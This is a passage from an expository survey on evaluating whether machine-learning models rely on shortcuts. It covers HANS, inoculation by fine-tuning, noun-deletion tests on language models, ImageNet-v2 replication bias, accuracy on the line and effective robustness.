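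As with any test that deletes information, a high hypothesis-only score doesn't show that a model given both sentences relies on the clues. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) took items that a hypothesis-only model answered correctly and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. It found that a model trained on both sentences could still follow the premise when a strong clue in the hypothesis pointed to a different label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models trained on the full input do rely on clues in one part of it, depending on the task and the data.

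Reliance also differs between models trained on the same data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model search MNLI for surface patterns that predict a label, and kept ten. Another language model then edited each pattern out of a sample of items while preserving the relation between the sentences. They counted a classifier as using a pattern if its probability for the associated label fell by more than a small threshold. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Neither used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, though it made the associated label's odds about ten times as high. An audit found that 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label. Some edits removed several patterns together, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit.

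### HANS and the word-overlap heuristics

Word overlap is a clue that involves both sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect it. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of non-entailed hypotheses. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that 2,158 MNLI training pairs with complete overlap are entailments and 261 are not. A model could therefore do well by assuming that overlap means entailment.

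To test whether models did so, they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. It targets three heuristics, each a narrower version of the one before. The heuristic gives the right answer in half the items and the wrong answer in the other half. The table shows BERT's accuracy on each half.

| Heuristic: a premise entails… | Example where it fails | BERT, heuristic right | BERT, heuristic wrong |
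|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI but averaged about 55% over the six groups in HANS, where guessing gives 50% because there are only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Separate scores for the two labels show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, a pattern that the average alone does not distinguish from guessing.

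HANS items are new sentences, not edited MNLI items, so they may be harder for other reasons. Crowd workers who passed simple control questions, about half the participants, scored 76% on a sample of HANS, whereas workers in another study had scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists scored 97% on the HANS sample. But the crowd workers did about equally well when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%), while BERT averaged 97% and 12%. Difficult sentences would lower accuracy in both cases, so they can't explain the gap between BERT's two scores.

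### One hundred training runs of the same model

These scores came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

On MNLI, the runs' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. But on HANS items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. When the subject and object were swapped, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", one run got every item wrong and another got 66% right.

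A conclusion based on one run therefore may not hold for the architecture. One researcher could have trained BERT and reported that it ignores word order, while another, using the same code and data, could have reported that it partly uses word order. The standard test would not have revealed the difference. Some conclusions did hold for all 100 runs. No run scored above 14% on examples where the subsequence heuristic fails, or above 24% on examples where the constituent heuristic fails.

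McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that runs that did well on lexical overlap and runs that failed on it lie in separate basins, regions of possible weights where the training error is low.

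Some newer models still have this problem. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa averaged about 74% on HANS over three runs, compared with about 52% for BERT. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a LLaMA model trained on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% on HANS items where the answer is non-entailment, and a Qwen model scored 45.1%. A training method that also gave the models general principles for the task raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, about the level of guessing.

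### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on perturbed items may mean that a model cannot handle them, or only that its training data lacked similar examples. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to tell these apart. The researcher takes a model trained on the original data, fine-tunes it on a small number of perturbed items, and then tests it again on the original test set and on perturbed items it has not seen.

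Liu and colleagues applied this to altered MNLI items made by other researchers, using two models that predate BERT. They distinguished three outcomes:

| After brief training on perturbed items | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed score rises to near the original score, which stays high | Gap in the original training data | "and true is true" added to every hypothesis |
| Both scores stay about where they were | Weakness of the model | Spelling errors |
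| Original score falls | Conflict between the two sets | Numerical reasoning |

Adding the phrase "and true is true" reduces the word overlap between the sentences without affecting the answer. The ESIM model needed only 100 altered items to close more than 90% of the accuracy gap, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI items stayed high. The same happened with "and false is not true", which introduces a negation. The models probably only needed to learn to ignore a fixed phrase. These results show that the original failure was easy to repair, but not that the models stopped using negation as a clue elsewhere.

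The test with misspelled words had the second outcome. Further training barely helped, even for a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter. The experiments used at most 1,000 perturbed items, so a much larger number might have worked.

The numerical items illustrate the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its accuracy on ordinary items fell substantially. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, so Liu and colleagues looked for clues in the perturbed set and found three rules that need no arithmetic:

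- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This is right for all 1,235 such items.
- If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer neutral. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 items.
- Otherwise, answer entailment. This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 items.

Together, the rules correctly answer 6,233 of the 7,596 items, or 82%. A high score on this perturbed set after inoculation is therefore as doubtful as a high score on the original. The method is also uninformative when almost all the perturbed items share a label, because a model can then learn to give that label every time.

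McCoy and colleagues had run a larger experiment of this kind. They suspected that MNLI was the cause of BERT's poor HANS results, because other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects. They fine-tuned the pretrained model again, this time on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. It then scored a rounded 100% on all six groups of HANS items, and 84.4% on MNLI, compared with 84.1% before. This is consistent with a gap in the original training data.

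BERT might merely have learned the HANS templates, so "Right for the Wrong Reasons" also tested it with some of them withheld from training. BERT still got every pair with swapped subject and object right when those pairs were withheld. But its accuracy fell to 0% on withheld passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". The training data still contained passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned to treat the passive as a sign of non-entailment. The extra training on HANS-like examples also raised accuracy on short sentences comparing two things, which HANS does not contain, from 28% to 73% where word overlap was misleading. On long ones, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%.

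*Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) built this kind of check into inoculation by controlling how the test items differ from those used in the extra training. The results were less encouraging for tables. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) tested a RoBERTa model that judged hypotheses against Wikipedia fact boxes, and found that inoculating it with altered items lowered its overall performance.

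### Deleting the nouns

A more drastic test removes words that a reader would need. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from test items. In other experiments, they deleted other classes of words or shuffled the word order. They tested eight large language models and several smaller models trained for the task. People had found many of the items without nouns difficult or impossible to label, so retained accuracy is the warning sign in this test.

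They compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset built in three rounds, for which annotators wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models. This reduced the scope for simple clues. Since models start from different scores on the two datasets, they measured the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

*R* = 100 × (*s*_perturbed − *c*) / (*s*_intact − *c*)

Here *s* is accuracy and *c* is chance accuracy, which is 33.3% with three labels. A model that loses no accuracy has an *R* of 100%, and a model that falls to chance has an *R* of 0%. RoBERTa, for example, scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% without nouns, a gap of 15 points. Its *R* is 39.5/54.5, or 72%. OLMo 3 7B, a small language model with public training data, had a similar gap on ANLI, about 17 points on average, but its *R* there is only 14% because it had far less accuracy above chance to lose.

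| System | MNLI, intact | *R* without nouns | ANLI, intact | *R* without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
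| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons first | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. That result comes from one model, tested on 400 MNLI items and 400 items per ANLI round.

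Even a perfect reader's *R* would not be zero, because some MNLI pairs, such as "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me", contain no nouns and so don't change when nouns are deleted. MNLI may have more of these pairs than ANLI, whose first two rounds use Wikipedia passages. This could explain part of the difference between the datasets.

### Correcting for drift towards one answer

Many of the language models kept giving the same answer when the text was damaged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of intact MNLI items and to 87% of those without nouns. Such a model may still, for instance, score "entailment" higher on items where it is correct than on items where it is not, even though another answer almost always scores highest. Its raw accuracy then overstates the loss of information.

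Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by recentring the scores that a model gives to each possible answer. For each type of perturbation, they averaged the score of each answer over all the items and subtracted that average before picking the highest-scoring answer:

corrected score of answer *a* on item *i* = *s*(*i*, *a*) − mean of *s*(*j*, *a*) over all items *j*

This correction removes a constant preference for one answer without using the correct labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* on MNLI without nouns was 22% before the correction and 49% after it. Without the correction, the model would have seemed to depend on the nouns much more than the other models. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not provide scores for their answers, so their figures in the table are uncorrected. Mistral's 36%, the lowest for MNLI, may therefore be too low.

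The smaller models could partly adapt to the missing words through training. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI without nouns rose from 72.8% to 77.7% when its training data had no nouns either. The OLMo models showed no such adaptation when prompted with five noun-free examples, which helped about as much as five ordinary ones.

### Shortcuts or memorisation

MNLI has been public for years, so a language model might have memorised its items and could reproduce their answers even with the nouns removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran three contamination checks to test for this.

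They first hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On tasks with two sentences, the model restored the exact word in 43–70% of cases, but this could reflect copying rather than memorisation, because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the figure fell to 23–35%, and the model restored words from ANLI about as often as words from MNLI.

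Another check used the probability that a model assigns to the least likely words of an item, which tends to be higher for text from its training data. For OLMo 3 32B, these probabilities were highest on the first two rounds of ANLI, but Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.

They also searched OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences from the test items, using the OLMo 2 data because no index was available for OLMo 3. They found text from 72% of the premises in the first round of ANLI and 71% in the second, but from only 21% of MNLI premises. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared. The models had evidently seen many of the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI, but probably few of the complete test items. If familiar text protected a model against missing nouns, the model should have done better on ANLI.

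Within a dataset, items whose premises appeared in the data were also no more robust than the other items. Of 80 comparisons between the two groups, 7 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. About 4 would do so by chance, and the 7 differences went in both directions. However, the search could find only exact copies, so it would have missed premises that had been reworded or reformatted.

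Clues in the hypothesis had a clearer effect. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained their own hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 54.3% on MNLI, and split the items into easy and hard as Gururangan and colleagues had done. When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less accuracy on easy items than on hard ones, and when they shuffled the words, 10.2 points less. They then kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no", "never" and the other function words. This time, easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones in the two OLMo models and Qwen3.8-27B. This reversal would follow if the models had been using function words as clues, whereas memorisation does not predict it.

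The pattern did not appear consistently in the other models. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accept that they cannot rule out memorisation of MNLI by the models that run on a company's servers, because those models' training data is unknown.

### New items with and without clues

They therefore made 368 new items that none of the tested models could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not in the experiment, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for each premise in two styles. For the MNLI style, the two models received MNLI's instructions and some of its examples. For the other style, the instructions ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and a pair stayed in the set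 only if every label matched the intended one. This left 168 items in MNLI style and 148 without the clues. The other 52 items paired sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article.

| Words left in the item | *R*, MNLI style | *R*, without known clues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were removed. When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed for all seven models tested this way. Memorisation cannot explain either result, because the items were new. Without nouns, results on the MNLI-style items were also close to those on MNLI itself, so shortcuts alone can produce that level of robustness.

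This comparison also avoids the main weakness of comparing MNLI with ANLI, because the premises in both styles come from the same sources. The hypotheses still differ in other ways. Those without the clues are longer, so they may keep more useful content when only nouns and verbs remain, which could contribute to the reversal. Most items also had only one annotator.

The items without known clues may contain unknown ones. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models wrote hypotheses for SNLI premises, and classifiers that used only the hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's classifier scored 41.9% on the items without known clues, not far above guessing, and 65.5% on the items in MNLI style. But it was trained on MNLI's human-written hypotheses, so it might miss clues peculiar to the two language models.

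All the models scored between 93% and 98% on the items without known clues when every word was in place. They could therefore judge the relation between two sentences without the usual clues. A model may have the ability a benchmark was meant to test even if it could solve the benchmark by a shortcut. On MNLI, a model that follows the clues and one that draws the inference get similar scores. The new items were easier than MNLI, partly because unclear ones had been removed, so the scores do not show how well the models handle harder inferences.

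### Answers from prior knowledge

A model can also remain accurate after information is removed because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis showed this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. They took 1,519 yes-or-no questions and altered only the passages. A classifier that used only the wording of the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, no better than answering "yes" every time (64.9%), so the questions seem to contain few clues like those in MNLI.

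As the evidence got worse, most of the models answered "yes" more often. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. With no evidence, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC. On MNLI without premises, the same models kept 26–51%.

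With only nouns and verbs left in the passages, the models kept 83–96% on BioASQ, compared with 38–47% on MNLI. They probably kept so much on BioASQ because they knew the biomedical facts. They showed no sign of having memorised the questions. On related questions that ask for a specific fact, the share they kept without evidence was similar for older questions and for ones written after several of the models were trained. OLMo 3 32B kept 77% and OLMo 3 7B kept 64%, as one would expect if the larger model had retained more facts from its training.

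Such knowledge is useful to someone who wants correct medical answers, but it makes the score invalid as a measure of how well a model reads evidence. Gupta and colleagues separated prior knowledge from reading by changing the facts in their tables. One table gave 29 March 1979 as the release date of the album *Breakfast in America*, which contradicts the hypothesis that it came out at the end of that year. Changing the month to December makes the hypothesis true according to the table, though it is still false in the world. They found that their RoBERTa model relied more on knowledge from its pretraining than on the table.

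## ImageNet photographs collected a second time

When a model loses accuracy on reviews and sentence pairs that researchers deliberately rewrote, the loss may be a sign of shortcuts. To judge such a loss, it helps to know how far accuracy can fall when nobody deliberately alters a cue. An experiment by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, can serve as a control. They collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points.

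### Repeating the recipe

ImageNet's creators had gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other image searches, then asked workers on Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr that people had uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed workers the definition of a class and a grid of 48 pictures, and asked them to select every picture that showed an object of that class. At least ten workers judged each picture.

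A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Recht and colleagues mixed some original test photographs into the grids to estimate their selection frequencies too. For each class, they drew ten new photographs with roughly the same spread of frequencies as the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. Researchers call the resulting set of 10,000 photographs ImageNet-v2.

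The model with the highest accuracy on the original photographs fell from 82.9% on those to 72.2% on the new ones, and the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The margin of error for a test of this size is at most about one point, so these drops are too large to be due to sampling error.

Another possible explanation was overuse of the original test set, since researchers had been tuning models on the same photographs for almost ten years and could have inflated the scores. If so, later models should have improved little on new photographs, but each extra point on the original set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder for the models. They acknowledged that overuse could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not show up in this comparison.

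They also built two other test sets from the same candidates:

| How they chose ten photographs per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels. Even so, average accuracy varied by about 14 points between the sets, roughly as much as accuracy varied among all the tested networks newer than AlexNet. A ten-point gap can therefore come from a detail of how people select the items. The first row is puzzling because the original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so a set averaging 0.73 should have been about as easy.

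### A biased match

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a statistical explanation. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's selection frequency, and the errors do not cancel out when researchers use that estimate to choose pictures. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles have identical records, but the fair coins will still land heads only half the time on later flips.

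A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects photographs. Suppose each worker selects a clear photograph with a probability of 90% and an unclear one with a probability of 60%. Of the original photographs, 80% are clear. Only 30% of the Flickr candidates are clear, because nobody has filtered them yet. The probability that exactly eight of ten workers select a photograph is:

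clear: 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 19.4%

unclear: 45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² = 12.1%

Among photographs with eight votes, the share of clear ones is therefore:

originals: (0.8 × 0.194) / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) = 86.5%

candidates: (0.3 × 0.194) / (0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.121) = 40.7%

A candidate with eight votes is much more likely than an original with eight votes to be an unclear photograph that received extra votes by chance. If a researcher matches the two sets at every number of votes, both have a recorded average selection frequency of 84%. But only 61% of the new photographs are clear, and a fresh group of workers would select the new photographs 78% of the time. A model that gets 85% of clear photographs and 45% of unclear ones right would score 77% on the original set and 69% on the new one. This gap of almost 8 points appears even though the model is equally accurate on each kind of photograph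 in both sets.

Engstrom and colleagues derive the size of the bias for a simple case. They describe the candidates' true frequencies by a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *α* and *β*. The originals follow the same kind of curve with parameters *α* + 1 and *β*. If *n* workers judge each photograph, the new set's distribution is a mixture:

new set = *n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*) × originals + (*α* + *β*)/(*n* + *α* + *β*) × candidates

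With *α* = *β* = 2 and ten workers, about 71% of the new set has the intended distribution, and the other 29% is no better than the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the intended share rises to 91%, but it stays below 100% for any finite number of workers.

Engstrom and colleagues checked whether this had happened to ImageNet-v2 by having 40 new workers judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new photographs. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the workers were screened more strictly, but the new photographs now had the lower average. When they repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' data with five workers' votes per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noisier estimates make the bias worse.

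### Correcting the match

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would score on ImageNet-v2 if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original set. They began by reweighting the new photographs according to their votes:

adjusted accuracy = sum over *k* of (accuracy on new photographs with *k* votes out of 40) × (share of originals with *k* votes)

This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some of the original bias remained, because even 40 votes are a noisy measure. The jackknife, a standard technique for estimating such bias, recalculates an estimate with one observation left out at a time, here one worker's votes. Leaving out a worker makes the bias slightly worse, and the size of that change indicates how much bias remains. Correcting for it reduced the drop to 4.6 points.

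Their last method modelled the true frequencies directly. They fitted one set of curves to the distribution of true frequencies and another to accuracy at each true frequency, allowing for chance in the votes. The estimated drop was 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5, so the faulty match would account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The rest could come from overuse of the original test set or from other differences between the photographs.

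Standard scoring accepts only one label per photograph, even if it shows several objects. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to ImageNet-v2 having more such photographs. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that about 24% of ImageNet-v2 photographs have two valid labels and another 24% have more than two. The effect of these photographs can't simply be added to that of selection frequency, because workers may also be less likely to select a photograph that shows several objects.

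*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes much of the accuracy drop on new test sets to a larger share of images that are confusing to networks. Shortcuts could still contribute to this difficulty. For example, a network that associates the sea with ships may misclassify another object photographed in front of the sea, even though a person would recognize it easily.

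### Accuracy on the line

An ImageNet model's accuracy on the original test set almost determines its accuracy on the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other data. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on familiar and unfamiliar data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many pairs of test sets, the points fell close to a straight line.

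The lines fit more closely when both accuracies are transformed. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a raw line with a slope above 1 would eventually predict impossible scores. The logit transform of an accuracy *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues used the closely related probit transform, Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in transformed new accuracy. Miller and colleagues also found that training a model for longer or on more images usually moved it along the line but not away from it.

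Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty *τ*, each model has a skill *s*, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*). If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², then:

accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

The probit of accuracy is then linear in skill on both test sets, so the two scores are linearly related on the probit scale. Suppose the new set is harder but has the same spread of difficulty, and every model's probit score falls by 0.4. A model at 50% drops to about 34%, one at 90% to about 81%, and one at 98% to about 95%. The drops are 16, 9 and 3 points, even though the images have become harder by the same amount for all three models and none uses a shortcut. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

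Accuracy on a new test set does not always follow a line when plotted against accuracy on the original. One task was to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

### Effective robustness

When stronger models lose less accuracy, a raw gap partly measures how strong a model is. Researchers therefore also calculate effective robustness, which compares a model with others at its level:

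effective robustness = new accuracy − new accuracy that the line predicts from original accuracy

Recht and colleagues provide the figures for an example. They had also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten classes. The line they fitted to the untransformed scores was:

predicted new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

| Network | Original | New | Gap | Predicted new | Effective robustness |
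|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 76.9% | +0.6 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 85.3% | −0.1 |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 93.6% | +1.9 |

Cuda-convnet's raw gap is almost four times PyramidNet's, but most of that difference is what the line predicts for networks of such different accuracy. Their effective robustness differs by only 1.3 points, which is little given margins of error of one to two points on each new score. The raw gaps are therefore weak evidence that cuda-convnet depends much more on spurious features.

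The same gap can also put one model above the line and another below it. If a network with cuda-convnet's original accuracy lost 8 points, it would score 80.5% on the new set, 3.6 points above the line. A network with PyramidNet's original accuracy and the same loss would score 90.4%, 3.2 points below the line. A rule that treats every gap above 5 points as reliance on shortcuts would classify both networks as relying on them.

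Effective robustness can miss a shortcut that all the models share. A score of zero means only that a model loses as much accuracy as other models with similar accuracy on the original test set. If they all rely on the same cue, the fitted line already includes its effect. The score also depends on which models the researcher used to fit the line. Miller and colleagues found that, on wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, so a line fitted to one group would give misleading scores for the other.

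*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models. It examines whether models that do well on one unfamiliar test set also do well on others, after removing the part of each score that accuracy on familiar data predicts. Without this correction, the scores might be correlated only because some models are stronger overall.

### Subsets where better models do worse

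On most benchmarks, models that score higher on the original test set also score higher on the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers took this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare, because a harmful shortcut should raise the original score and lower the new one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over very different items can produce this trend.

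Invented numbers show how. Suppose that 30% of the new items lack a cue that was useful in the original data. Model A relies on the cue more than model B and has the higher original score:

| Model | 70% of new items, cue present | 30% of new items, cue absent | All new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 72% |

Model A is better on average, as the line would predict, but it is worse by 15 points on the items without the cue.

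In real data nobody knows in advance which items these are, so Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method that searches for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with original accuracy. It needs hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same source and a record of which new items each model gets right. Trying every subset would be impossible, so the method gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. They counted the trend as reversed if the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

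| Task | What differs in the new data | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Finding signs of disease in chest X-rays | Hospital system | 75% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Demographic groups | 50% |
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 25% or 40%, depending on the hospital |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Source of the photographs | 30% |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | Camera location | 25% |
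| Recognising objects in drawings and photographs | Artistic style | 6% |

On all 71,433 new chest X-rays, the correlation between original and new accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for items that reversed the correlation, much as Sturm had chosen filters that changed a music program's score. But they selected the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlations on another, so the reversal wasn't specific to the models used in the search. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation. On the items that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, which suggests that difficulty alone does not produce a reversal. The effect was weaker but still present when the two groups of models came from different architecture families.

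Showing that spurious features caused the reversals is harder. The researchers had clinical records for the X-rays, and found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or disease of the lining around the lungs. Most of the other datasets had no such records, and AI-generated descriptions did not reliably identify what the selected items had in common. Wrong labels in the new data could also contribute to the reversals, because a better model should agree with a wrong label less often.

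Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations show that models with higher original accuracy tended to do worse on these subsets, but they don't show that the best model came last. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their own summary. They wrote in the preprint that the positive trend "is often an artifact" of averaging, and in the published version that it "can be" one.

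Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general-purpose vision-language models that had no specific training for these tasks. Models that scored higher on the original data still tended to score higher on the selected subsets, with correlations of 0.62 or higher. The researchers do not interpret this as robustness, since the original data may have been just as unfamiliar to the models as the new data, or the models may have been trained on both.

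A related argument is that many benchmarks can't reveal shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* contends that benchmarks with this trend lack the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a requirement for a suitable test: non-causal correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new data. The earlier formula for the gap, *L*(*a* − *b*), leads to a similar conclusion, since the gap is zero whenever the cue is equally reliable in both datasets.

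### Wrong labels in the training data

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on the original and new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, and mislabelled some training images. They trained the networks to fit every training image, including the mislabelled ones, then tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less informative. The networks that did better on the original kind of data also did better on the new kind when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on the new kind when many were wrong.

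The results were similar for more than 400 networks that classified satellite images, with the region of the world as the spurious cue. The trend reversed only when the networks had fitted all the wrong labels. It stayed positive when the labels were correct or when training stopped before that point, so the spurious cue alone was not enough to reverse the trend in this experiment.

Sanyal and colleagues explain this by nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. The causal features point to the correct label, so a network can fit a wrong one only by using something else about the image. This may do little harm on similar data, but it makes the network sensitive to changes that should not matter. For a simplified linear model, they prove that if a shift changes only nuisance features, an item that the model had classified as positive becomes negative with a probability of at least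 1 − e^(−Γ), where:

Γ = *k*(*τγ* − *C*/*k*)² / (2*σ*²*M*²)

The model uses *k* nuisance features, whose weights lie between *τ* and *M* in size. The shift pushes against these weights with an average strength of *γ* and varies randomly by *σ*. *C* is the model's highest positive score, and the result holds if *C* is no greater than *τγk*. With *τ* = *M* = *σ* = 1, *γ* = 0.5 and *C* = 5, the probability of an error is at least 46% for 20 nuisance features and at least 94% for 40.

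More training data does not necessarily help. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger training set contains more of them, and the model may use more nuisance features to fit them all. In simulations with wrong labels, adding data raised accuracy on the original kind of data and lowered it on the new kind.

### Whether causal features transfer better

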